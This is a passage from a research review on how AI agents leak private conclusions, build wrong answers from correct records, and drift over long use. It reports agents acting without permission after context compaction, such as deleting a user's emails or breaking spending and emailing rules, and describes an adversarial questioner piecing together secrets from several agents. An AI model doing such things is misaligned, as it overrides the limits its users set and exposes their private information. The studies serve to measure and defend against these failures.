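The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Qiao and colleagues tried three instructions: report only what the task needs, disclose only what suits the recipient and purpose, and follow the applicable privacy law and policy. Without reasoning, the instructions barely reduced leakage across four models, from 89.4% to between 86.7% and 88.0%.

The same instructions worked better with reasoning switched on, though the model still leaked in more than two-thirds of cases. The instruction to report only what the task needs reduced leakage from 81.4% to 69.8%, but completion also fell, from 97.9% to 94.2%. With the legal instruction, leakage was higher, at 73.3%, but completion was 99.0%. A plausible explanation for the improvement is that reasoning lets the model compare its draft with the instruction before it answers.

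Qiao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, or trained it further, using a method called TOP-Align. They first trained it on 1,500 answers that completed the task safely, then used 1,800 pairs of answers to teach it to prefer the safe one. The worse answer in each pair leaked the conclusion, gave needless private detail, or refused a task that the model could have done safely. A model trained only against leaks could learn to avoid them by refusing to answer.

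On 500 new cases, this training cut leakage from 78.4% to 64.8%, while completion fell from 98.8% to 97.4%. With the three instructions, leakage on the same cases was between 74.0% and 75.2%. These cases contain fewer verbal clues to the conclusion than TOP-Bench, and the untrained model already leaked about ten points less on them, so the 64.8% is not directly comparable with the 88.6%. The same method produced the training material and the test cases, so the gain might be smaller on a real mailbox. It might also be smaller on another model.

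### Information spread across several agents

In TOP-Bench one agent reads everything, but companies may instead give each department its own agent with its own data. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested whether private conclusions can still form when another agent questions these agents in turn.

In one of their examples, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second knows what each customer bought, and the third has insurance claims. Each agent gives a truthful answer that looks harmless given only its own data. From these answers, the questioner learns that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and has no diagnosed heart condition, and it infers that he is monitoring himself for an undiagnosed one.

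The questioner in this study is an adversary, unlike the agent in TOP-Bench, which uncovers a secret by accident while doing a legitimate task. Patil and colleagues give the questioner a correct plan in advance, listing whom to ask and for what, to approximate the most that an attacker with good planning could extract. Their 119 scenarios include harmless conclusions as well as sensitive ones, because an agent could keep every secret by blocking every question, but it would then be useless.

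They compared several defences on three models. In the simplest, each agent reasons step by step but knows only its own data. In a better-informed version, each agent also has a list of the sensitive combinations and a history of earlier questions. In the "theory of mind" defence, each agent also explicitly estimates what the questioner already knows and is trying to find out. In the "consensus" defence, the agents show one another their past exchanges with the questioner and vote, and a single vote to block is enough. Each cell below gives the share of sensitive attempts blocked, then the share of harmless ones that succeeded.

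| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini-2.5-pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| With sensitive list and history | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Theory of mind | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Consensus | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Information about the danger was enough for GPT-5, but the other two models made little use of it until the prompt told them to work out the questioner's aim or let them confer. Part of the consensus result may come from the veto rule. When a single agent voted several times and blocked if any vote was to block, it stopped 97.1% of sensitive attempts with Qwen3-32B and 92.7% with Gemini. It also spoiled more harmless attempts, so conferring seems mainly to help agents tell sensitive attempts from harmless ones.

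Patil and colleagues also counted how often a defence both blocked the sensitive conclusion and allowed the matching harmless one. The highest rate for any model and defence was 61.8%. All the stronger defences start with a description of the combination that needs protection. A company would have to find that combination first, and the number of candidates roughly doubles with each added source.

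### Contextual integrity

Whether a disclosure is wrong depends on who receives it. The manager should see the restaurant charge, and a career adviser might reasonably see the job search. Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity addresses such cases. In Lahjouji and Colaco's summary, privacy is the appropriate flow of information, and what is appropriate depends on the setting, the roles of the people involved and the norms they share.

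The theory describes a flow of information by five things: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, called the transmission principle. Changing any of these can change whether the flow is appropriate. In the expense report, the information is about the user, the assistant sends it on her behalf, and her manager receives it. The terms are those of an expense claim, which cover the cost and business purpose of a lunch but not her career plans.

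*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to 125 synthetic workplace tasks in which an agent gathers material from email, chat and meetings and sends someone a message. The recipient may be a superior, a subordinate, a colleague, another part of the organisation or an outsider. In the standard setting, each task includes four pieces of information that the message needs and four that the recipient should not get, such as a negotiator's walk-away price.

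Across nine models from 2024 and 2025, the agent disclosed at least one forbidden item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate but also passed on only 53.1% of the needed information, while Grok-3 had the highest rate and passed on 95.0%. In general, agents that passed on more of the needed information also disclosed more forbidden information, and the larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than the smaller ones.

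Ordinary requests can lead an agent to disclose more, as GPT-5 did when the user urged it to be thorough. When she also listed useful places to look without first removing anything confidential, the share of cases with a disclosure nearly doubled, and the agent conveyed less of what the message needed. A general instruction to withhold sensitive information lowered GPT-5's disclosure rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but it also lowered the share of needed information conveyed from 93.0% to 81.0%. Asking it to consider the sender, the recipient and each item in turn resulted in a similar disclosure rate (22.1%) and preserved slightly more of the needed information (84.9%).

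*CI-Work* tests whether agents withhold items that are sensitive on their own, so it doesn't cover conclusions drawn by combining sources. It is still relevant to them because agents often failed to withhold a secret stated openly in one document, and a secret that emerges only from several documents is harder to notice. These results also come from simulated tools and an LLM judge, though the judge agreed with human labels 83% to 91% of the time.

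Another benchmark, CIMemories, tests for the same problem in an assistant's long-term memory. Each test pairs a synthetic user profile with a task, such as writing a letter to a landlord, and labels what the model may share. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports violation rates on CIMemories of up to 69% for individual attributes. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the benchmark to show that models became worse at distinguishing necessary from inappropriate sharing after apparently benign fine-tuning. A provider could therefore introduce this problem while improving something else.

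### Facts from separate conversations

CIMemories gives the assistant ready-made memories. In real use, an assistant accumulates them, and two facts that were harmless when stored may together reveal something private months later. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 288 synthetic cases of this kind for *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* In one example, a user mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. In a third session, the agent sees a public directory that links the code to a counselling programme at a named clinic. When the user later asks for a packing list for her next appointment, the agent may mention the counselling even though the list doesn't need it.

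The researchers tested six memory systems, which are programs that decide what to record from each conversation and what to retrieve later. The same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote all the answers in the main comparison. A case counted as a disclosure only if, in at least two of three attempts, the answer named the service, the place and the date and linked them to the right person. This happened in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. The rate was 22.9% when the model had the complete conversations and zero when it had no history.

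The rates are lower partly because the systems forget information. LangMem, which had the lowest rate, delivered the service, place and date to the model in only 60.2% of trials. Memory can also make particular cases worse. Of the 40 cases that leaked with a system called A-Mem, 15 did not leak when the model had the full conversations.

In the test that comes closest to isolating the effect of combining records, Yang and colleagues substituted unrelated labels for the names and reference numbers that linked one record to another. They compared disclosure before and after the change in 207 cases where the service, place and date were still visible. Disclosure fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with the MemGPT memory system, from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem, and from 25.6% to 8.7% with the original sessions. The model had the same sensitive details before and after, but fewer ways to connect them to a person.

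These rates are far below TOP-Bench's 88.6%, and differences in design explain much of the gap. Every fragment in TOP-Bench appears in a result that the agent needs for its task, and the standard prompt does not mention privacy. Yang and colleagues told the model not to volunteer unnecessary private facts, set tasks that did not depend on the secret, and required three details to count a leak. Their models were also small, with 3 to 31 billion parameters, and in the main comparison only about 14% to 20% of answers met the completion standard. Neither study's results give a general leakage rate for agents.

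Yang and colleagues then tested five remedies on A-Mem and MemGPT. A stronger privacy instruction barely changed disclosure with A-Mem (13.9% to 13.2%) but roughly halved it with MemGPT (11.1% to 5.9%). Masking personal details stopped the disclosures entirely, but with A-Mem it also cut task completion from 20.2% to 5.2%. Retrieving a single record had a similar effect on disclosure, with a smaller drop in completion. Removing the links between records also reduced disclosure without lowering overall completion much, although answers became less useful on tasks that depended on the content of the memories.

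The best result came from having a second model edit the answer before anyone received it. Disclosure fell to zero with A-Mem and 0.3% with MemGPT, and completion rose to about 28%. The rise came mostly from tasks that required the answer to omit unrelated personal details, so it doesn't mean that this filter made the agent better at its work. The filter was also given what each task permitted, which a company would have to write itself and get right. Three LLM judges scored the answers, without a systematic human check.

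Another approach is information-flow control, in which each piece of data carries a label, anything the agent derives from it inherits the label, and a policy limits where labelled data may go. Lahjouji and Colaco found this to be the only mechanism in their survey that covers both combined conclusions and inference across sessions. It can work even if nobody has foreseen the conclusion. For example, if nothing derived from the user's search history may reach her manager, her job hunt stays out of the expense report. However, labels can block information the task needs. A rule that also covered the calendar would remove the lunch that the report is about.

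An assistant's reply can imply a sensitive fact about the user even when a filter catches every secret stated outright. For example, a trip plan built around step-free hotels and a nearby hospital may reveal an illness without mentioning it. *InferPriv* (2026) tested this on 950 cases by giving a second language model only the assistant's reply and asking it to guess a sensitive fact about the user. The second model could infer such facts substantially more often than the replies disclosed them directly.

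## Tests of wrong answers built from correct records

An agent that links records can expose a secret, but it can also link them badly and get a wrong answer, as the refund agent did when it subtracted euros from dollars. Most research on such errors concerns agents that answer business questions by querying databases, usually in a language called SQL. To use two tables together, the agent joins them by pairing each row of one table with every row of the other that has the same value in a chosen column, called the key.

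### How a join goes wrong

A key may not identify the same thing in both tables. If the shop's agent joins orders to support messages by email address, and a couple share an address, the join attaches each partner's orders to the other's messages. An agent can also miss a match that exists. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a book whose identifier is bid_123 in one table and bref_123 in another. Unless the agent notices the different prefixes, its join leaves the book out.

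Companies are harder to match than books because they change owners. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) compares two official channels of the same company registry. Both channels listed a parent company for 248 companies, but the parent identifiers matched in only 64.9% of cases, and the parents were substantively different in 18.5%. Some disagreements were errors. Others arose because ownership had changed between the two snapshots, so each record was correct for its own date.

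Even a correct key can produce a wrong total. Suppose a customer has placed three orders of $100 each and opened two support tickets. The agent joins orders to tickets on the customer number, which is right in both tables. Each order pairs with each ticket:

| Order | Order value | Support ticket |
|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 1 |
| A | $100 | 2 |
| B | $100 | 1 |
| B | $100 | 2 |
| C | $100 | 1 |
| C | $100 | 2 |

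Adding up the order values gives $600 of revenue from a customer who spent $300. This join multiplies each customer's revenue by their number of tickets and drops customers who have none. If a second customer also spent $300 but never contacted support, the query returns the correct total of $600 for the shop but the wrong revenue for both customers.

The agent can avoid the problem by counting the tickets for each customer before it joins the tables. Each order then pairs with a single row, and the sum is $300. Adding up only the distinct order values gives the wrong total, $100, because all three orders cost the same.

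Standard tests can miss such duplicates. BIRD, a widely used benchmark for turning questions into SQL, discards repeated rows before it compares an answer with the correct one. In *ModularSQL*, Zhou and Lin (2026) rescored the published answers of one system, run with three different models, on 1,532 BIRD questions. When they required the right number of copies of each row, accuracy fell by 5.8 to 6.8 percentage points. Some of these repeats would be harmless, such as a name that appears twice in a list, but they can produce wrong totals when somebody counts or sums the rows.

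### Mismatched definitions

Two systems can also use similar words for different groups. The consultancy Thoughtworks describes a US health insurance case in which an analyst asked an agent how many Medicare Advantage members with heart failure had returned to hospital within 30 days. Nobody belongs to both Medicare Advantage and Original Medicare at once. The claims database labelled them "MedicareAdvantage" and "OriginalMedicare", while the enrolment system used "Advantage" and "Traditional". The agent reconciled the two systems by using the label they shared, "Medicare", and so included both groups.

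The query ran without errors and the result passed the user's review, but a clinical reviewer noticed the problem days later. The number had looked plausible. If 20% of 1,000 Advantage patients and 16% of 3,000 Original Medicare patients had returned to hospital, the merged rate would be 17%, which is as believable as 20%.

Thoughtworks doesn't name the client or publish the trace, so the case is best taken as an illustration. Thoughtworks argues that companies have no control for the step where the agent reconciled the labels. That claim may be too strong, because the finished query specified the plan type "Medicare", and a reviewer who knew the distinction could have caught the error there.

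### Mismatched periods and the Robodebt scheme

Data can also cover different periods, or record a level at one moment instead of a flow over time. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) tested models on a retail database with daily stock counts. The models frequently added up the daily counts, which gave about 1,000 times the real stock. Questions about "last quarter" returned nothing, because the data ended in 2009 and the models counted back from the current date.

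Australia's Robodebt scheme is a costly example that predates AI agents. The government launched it in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry's final report, notes that the scheme covered payments as far back as 2010–11 and relied heavily on "income averaging". The tax office had each person's annual income, while people on benefits reported theirs every fortnight. The scheme spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the fortnightly reports.

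A person might earn $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she receives benefits and correctly reports no income.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The comparison makes it look as if she concealed $13,000 while on benefits. Both records are accurate, and the averaged figures add up to the correct annual income. The method would have worked only for people who earned the same amount every fortnight. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in her preface to the inquiry's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

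*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry, estimated that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government had pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The New Daily (2023) gives nearly the same figures for the money wrongfully recovered. The scheme was part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* lists costs of A$971 million across government agencies, A$1.2 billion for the debt settlement and A$112 million in compensation. Some of these amounts may overlap, so adding them could overstate the total.

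For most of its life, Robodebt was not a silent failure. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, it faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019. According to a statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. People who could have stopped it had heard about the problem about three years before that finding.

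### Stale copies and conflicting sources

A stale copy is a record that used to be correct. For example, the shop's agent might read a customer's old address in its own notes while the order database has the new one. Tests of this problem usually include a clue that the agent can find. *Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark built around simulated companies, includes an abandoned project plan alongside the current one, and price documents with validity periods. The agent has to check the dates and ignore the outdated record.

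Two current systems sometimes hold conflicting records. In another *Era by Eon* task, the customer-management systems Salesforce and HubSpot list the same deal with different amounts and closing dates, and the user asks which amount the company's forecast uses. One field identifies the system the company relies on. Without it, the agent could only guess or ask. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) tests this harder case with five streams of personal data, such as a planner, a self-report and a device log, which can be outdated, optimistic or incomplete. The agent must learn which streams to trust, and must decline to answer when the evidence is too weak. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) sets similar tasks with chats, emails, reports and slides that staff have revised several times.

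### Benchmarks with several databases

Ma and colleagues interviewed six companies that were building data agents and designed the Data Agent Benchmark around the difficulties the companies described. It has 104 questions over 17 datasets, and every question requires at least two databases. The researchers made public data messier by giving the same item different identifiers in different tables, swapping look-alike characters such as 0 and O, and moving values out of columns into sentences. Agents could run queries and write Python programs, and a program checked each response for the known answer.

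GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, did best, answering 57% of questions correctly on a single attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 48%. Given five attempts at each question, the best agent got 70% right at least once. The checking program accepts any response that contains the right answer, even if it also contains false statements.

An LLM judge then sorted a sample of the failures. Among the wrong answers, 57% came from a sound plan that the agent carried out badly, 31% from a plan that could not have worked, and 11% from choosing the wrong data. One of the bad plans was to average the books' average ratings, when the question called for the average of all their reviews. If one book has a single five-star review and another has 99 three-star reviews, averaging the two books' ratings gives 4.0, while averaging all 100 reviews gives 3.02.

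The exact percentages are uncertain, because a human reviewer fully agreed with the judge on only 20 of 30 runs, and a second LLM judge put bad plans almost level with bad execution, at 42% and 44%. But both judges ranked wrong data a distant third.

The benchmark doesn't measure how often combining sources causes an error, because many of its questions are also hard for other reasons. No agent answered any of the three questions about patents. Patent dates appear in many wordings, and the agents' search patterns missed some of them. The agents would probably have failed the same way with only one database.

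*Fan Out or Relay?* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect. Its tables belong to different owners, and some questions need data from one owner while others need data from two. On a set of 186 questions, Claude Sonnet got about 55% of the single-owner questions right but at most 22.4% of the two-owner ones. The two-owner questions may also be harder in other respects. The type of failure depended on the method. When the system queried all the owners in parallel, it rarely produced a wrong join. It declined to answer 78% to 90% of the questions because it never received the rows it needed to match, so a user would at least know that something was missing.

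In a large company, the agent must first find the right databases. *DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026) tests this with 815 tasks, each with 11 to 166 databases to choose from. In one task, the agent has to find a film in one database and then look up its title in a database of songs, so it must choose both databases and carry the title from the first query to the second. The table below shows how four models did on one version of the test. Each column counts only the tasks that also passed the checks in the earlier columns.

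| Model | Right databases | Also the right structure | Also correct query results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 34.6% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.1% | 33.1% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.7% | 28.8% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 55.8% | 31.0% | 10.4% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some requests leave out a condition that the scoring requires, so an agent could fail despite following the request as written. They also score the steps of the workflow, not the final answer to the user. The early losses are still informative, because the agents often found most but not all of the databases for a task, and a missing database can make the whole task impossible.

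On 105 tasks with ambiguous requests, the agents chose exactly the right databases 18% to 20% of the time. When they could ask one clarifying question, this rose to between 58% and 61%. A simulated user gave a useful reply whenever the question was relevant, and real users may be less helpful.

Agents that search for individual records make a different mix of mistakes. *OfficePrism* (2026) tests agents on 420 office tasks, each within a single business area. The best system failed 101 of them, and that system's typical mistake was to pick the wrong one of two similarly named records. In tasks that involved changing a database, 60% of the faults were a change to the wrong record or a wrong value in the right one. Agents can only read data in the Data Agent Benchmark, so it can't show this kind of damage.

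The benchmarks suggest that both messy data and the agents' own errors contribute to these failures. Messy data makes the tasks hard, but the agents in Ma and colleagues' test usually found the right tables and then planned or wrote the calculation badly. Practitioners often blame the data. Mishra (2026), a data architect at Salesforce, argues in *Why Intelligent AI Agents Fail* that the model is rarely the reason an agent fails in production, but the article gives no data to support this.

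### Shared definitions

The most studied remedy is to write down what the data means. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a semantic layer as a formal link between business concepts and the underlying tables. It defines each measure once and specifies which joins are allowed. For example, it might define "sales" as online sales only, or "stock" as the latest daily count.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested a simple version, a short text document that they added to the model's prompt. Three models answered 99 questions with and without it:

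| Model | Table structure only | With definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |

The document made more difference than the choice of model. The two researchers work for Cube, which sells semantic-layer software, but they published their questions and results. They also cite a study at the drug company Bayer in which a similar document raised GPT-4's accuracy on 60 drug-safety queries from 8.3% to 78.3%.

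A bigger problem with applying the result to agents is that each model wrote one query without looking at the data or correcting its mistakes. The setting most relevant here is an agent with tools. Rumiantsau and Fokeev mention an internal experiment in which such an agent, with equivalent knowledge, did no better than a model with only the table structure, but they don't report the details.

Ma and colleagues did test agents, and extra information helped them much less. Their agents normally received a description of each database and hints about problems in the data, including keys that didn't match. Removing the hints changed accuracy by +2 to −4 points. Removing the descriptions as well left accuracy 2 to 5 points lower than with both. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent can discover a mismatched prefix by looking at the tables, but can't learn from them that a company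 counts only online sales.

Hints can also mislead agents. In one case, an agent reached the right answer, then read an irrelevant hint about damaged keys and changed its answer to a wrong one. In another dataset, though, agents without the hint missed the damage and answered wrongly.

A stricter approach is to check every query against the definitions before running it. In *GROUND*, Pillai (2026) built a system that rejects queries with an unapproved join, a missing filter or the wrong unit of counting, and asks the model to try again. Pillai compared it with simpler set-ups on 100 questions about invented car-dealer data and 40 about real US vehicle-safety complaints. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the queries in every set-up.

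| What the model had | Right values, invented data | Double-counting, invented data | Right values, real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table structure | 0% | 15% | 65% |
| Retrieved table descriptions | 0% | 15% | 62% |
| Definitions | 50% | 0% | 68% |
| Definitions, access rules, approved joins and checks | 95% | 0% | 100% |

The definitions were enough to stop the double-counting. Without them, the model had counted each line of a repair order as a separate order, an error similar to the $600 one. The zeros in the first column are less striking than they look, because those set-ups lacked the filters that the company required and the rules on which dealers each user could see, which no model could have worked out from the table structure.

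Most of the full system's gain in accuracy over the definitions-only version came from the additional information in its prompt, although Pillai credits enforcement for much of the improvement, particularly for keeping users within the data they may see. Of the 82 invented-data questions that required a query, the full system got 78 right and the definitions-only version got 41. The checks sent only 9 questions back for revision, so at least 28 of the 37 extra correct answers must have come from the additional information. The full system used about five times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the simplest set-up.

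Checks also can't make a weak model competent. On deliberately difficult questions, the full system stopped the open model Llama 3.3 70B from breaking any filter or access rule. But the model got only 25% of the values right, compared with an average of 32% in the two simplest set-ups.

### Join keys, source labels and totals

No study here tests declared join keys on their own. Ma and colleagues included them in the hints, and Pillai combined them with several other rules. Pillai found bad joins in 12% of answers with only the table structure, 5% with definitions, and none with the full system. The last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same program that rejected bad joins also scored the answers.

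Research on agents' memories gives some support for labelling where information came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes an experiment by Kwon in which a memory kept an outdated conclusion but not its source. The agent then couldn't correct the conclusion and did worse than with no memory. Saving the source first fixed the problem. Similarly, the refund agent could check its old note about an overcharge if the note pointed to the two payment records. But a label doesn't settle which of two conflicting sources the agent should use. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) recommends ranking sources for this purpose, but its scored case study has only 10 finance questions, too few to show whether a ranking works.

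Zhou and Lin tested an automatic check for duplicates. It flags a query that fails, returns nothing, or returns a result in which at least 80% of the rows are repeats. A model then chooses among alternative queries, and a simple program removes repeats if there are still too many. The check flagged 77 of the 1,532 BIRD questions and raised the stricter accuracy score from 65.9% to 67.8%, with almost no extra computation. It would not have caught the $600 error, because a sum is a single row with no repeats. Even a list of the six order values with their order numbers would be only half repeats.

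A reconciliation total is better suited to that error. The agent adds up the orders before and after the join, and a change from $300 to $600 shows that something went wrong. In the example with two customers, however, the shop's overall revenue was $600 both before and after the join, so only a separate total for each customer would have exposed the mistake. Accountants have long used such comparisons, but none of these studies measures how much they help agents.

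Comparing totals cannot catch some errors. Robodebt's averaged fortnightly incomes added up to the correct annual income, and the merged patient groups in the readmission case would add up to the correct total for everyone on Medicare. To catch these errors, somebody has to state the missing fact, such as that income varies between fortnights or that the two Medicare groups must be kept separate. Thoughtworks recommends writing such facts as rules that a program enforces while the agent prepares its query, though it reports no test of this approach.

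## Experiments on behaviour that changes during long use

An agent's behaviour can change while its model and instructions stay the same, because the text the model reads changes as the agent works. Past cases build up in its memory, and the harness shortens old conversations to save space. Researchers have tested both effects by holding the model fixed and varying what it reads.

### Copying past cases

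Many agents store each finished task with what they did, and retrieve the most similar cases as examples for the next task. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this over long sequences of tasks. One agent wrote database queries about medical records (2,392 tasks), another predicted a car's path (2,000 tasks), and a third classified network attacks (1,200 tasks). Most runs used the model GPT-4o-mini.

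The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience following. It helps when the stored output is right, but otherwise the agent tends to repeat the mistake, and the new mistake may then enter the memory as another example. The refund agent's note about an overcharge could therefore affect other customers with dollar cards.

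The researchers compared four policies for adding cases to memory, all starting from the same 100 to 180 cases. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent got right.

| Cases added to memory | Medical queries | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those an LLM judge approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

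Two of the agents performed worse when they stored everything in memory than when they stored nothing. With the same model and tasks, performance stayed flat or declined over time when agents stored everything, but kept improving when they stored only correct cases.

To check that stored errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved cases but replaced its past outputs with correct ones. Its results improved at once. The gap between the original and corrected versions widened during the run when the agent stored everything, or everything the LLM judge approved, but closed under the strict policy.

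Deleting cases can also help. One policy removed a case if the agent had used it several times and the resulting outputs were poor on average. Combined with the strict check, this raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on medical queries and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks, with little change in driving. When the LLM judge scored the outputs, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. The judge lacked task knowledge, so its scores sometimes led the policy to delete good cases.

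The strict policy is hard to reproduce in a business. It represents a human reviewer, whom Xiong and colleagues simulated by comparing each output with a known answer. A shop has no answer key for its refunds, and a hurried employee might approve the mistaken overcharge. An LLM judge is easier for a business to use, but the results with one were mixed.

### Preferences that become standing rules

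A memory can also affect an unrelated task. In one scenario from *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, the agent remembers that the user skims novels. When the user later asks it to merge a large product catalogue, it may set the validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

The benchmark has 105 scenarios like this, each with certain settings marked as critical. The degradation rate is the share of critical settings for which a model chooses a worse value with memories than without them. Across eight models, the rate was 38% to 83% when the memories expressed a relevant bias, such as impatience or thrift, and 5% to 12% when they were neutral.

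These scenarios were designed to be worst cases. A language model revised each one over four attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible. It could see the tool while writing the memories, so the memories often shared words with the tool. To test the effect of this overlap, the researchers gave each scenario the memories written for a different one. The increase in drift over neutral memories fell from 74 to 63 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 43 to 18 for GPT-5.4. The matched wording therefore accounted for more than half of the effect in GPT-5.4 but little of it in Gemini.

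The problem persisted when three widely used memory programs selected what to store. They often kept a preference but dropped the circumstances in which the user had expressed it. For example, a remark about flying economy on holiday could become a general instruction to choose the economy option.

Tests of the internal activity of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, suggest that such memories affect it much as instructions do. The researchers compared the model's activity under opposite instructions, such as to be frugal or to spend freely. Irrelevant memories about thrift pushed the activity in the same direction as the instruction to be frugal. Pushing it back restored the right setting in 49 of 66 tool calls that had drifted.

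To see whether real tools are exposed, the researchers used a language model to scan 6,062 tools in a public registry. It flagged 608 (10%) as having a setting that personal memories might shift, such as whether a software project is private or public. The researchers then tried to induce drift in 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. If these rates held across the registry, about 510 flagged tools and 330 unflagged ones would be susceptible, though the second estimate is very rough because it rests on three tools. A tool counted as susceptible if a deliberate search found memories that shifted GPT-5.2's choice, but the study does not estimate how often this happens to users.

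Neither remedy tested was fully effective. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its degradation rate from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. A filter that removed irrelevant memories before the model saw them caught every biased memory in the benchmark, where personal life and work are clearly separate. But in 50 harder cases, it discarded 39% of the memories the agent needed and let through 10% of those it didn't need. One useful memory for planning meals was that the user follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer, which implies a vegetarian diet.

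### Rules lost in summaries

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches the limit, the harness usually has a model summarise it, removes the older text and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Compaction is a normal part of how agents run, unlike the bug that deleted earlier reasoning in Claude Code. However, a summary written to preserve progress on a task may leave out a rule that the user stated at the beginning.

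Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested this with nine tasks. In each one, the agent receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, then does routine work, and finally gets a request that would break the rule. A program checks whether the agent's last tool call does so. Chen ran each task three times on seven models, which gives 189 episodes for each condition. (The study's total of 1,323 covers seven conditions.)

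No model broke the rule while it was still in context. After one compaction, models broke it in 57 of the 189 episodes (30%), compared with 47% when the agent had never received a rule. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after ordinary compaction, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 did so in 59% of episodes.

The effect was largest for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit, which models broke in 50% of episodes after compaction. For actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database, the figure was 6%. A company that tests its agent only on obviously dangerous requests could therefore miss most of the problem.

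Two further tests show that the missing rule was the cause. Three LLM judges checked 81 of the compacted contexts for the rule. By majority vote, it had survived in 18, and no agent broke it in those. Agents broke it in 40% of the other 63, where it was missing. Chen also edited summaries for GLM-5.1 by hand. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left it out, and in none when Chen put it back.

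In Chen's results, violations depended on both the model that wrote the summary and the model that acted on it, although Chen concludes that only the first matters. When GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, each of three acting models broke the rule in 7% to 13% of runs. When DeepSeek wrote them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the rule in 33% of runs, GLM-5.1 in 53% and DeepSeek in 93%.

Chen deliberately set a tight limit on summary length, so the 30% is not an estimate for agents in ordinary use. In a separate test, violations rose from 7% with 300-word summaries to 28% with 15-word ones. Violations also rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds.

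Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found the same effect in a different setting. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, they sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions.

The matching 30% figures are a coincidence, but the two studies do agree on a more specific rate. The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 of Wang and colleagues' sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), close to Chen's 40%. It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, so keeping a rule in context reduces violations but doesn't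 always prevent them.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often summaries keep such instructions. They placed one of 15 instructions at the start of a conversation of about 100,000 tokens and had several programs and models summarise it. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the instructions. For GPT-5.4-mini, the rate ranged from 7% to 98%, depending mainly on the kind of conversation. Instructions were kept more often in shorter conversations, and usually when they came later or when the user marked them as important.

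The chat scenario used artificial conversations, each made by joining an average of 128 separate ones, so a summariser had some reason to treat an early instruction as out of date. But the loss also occurred in records of coding agents working on real software issues, where no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints.

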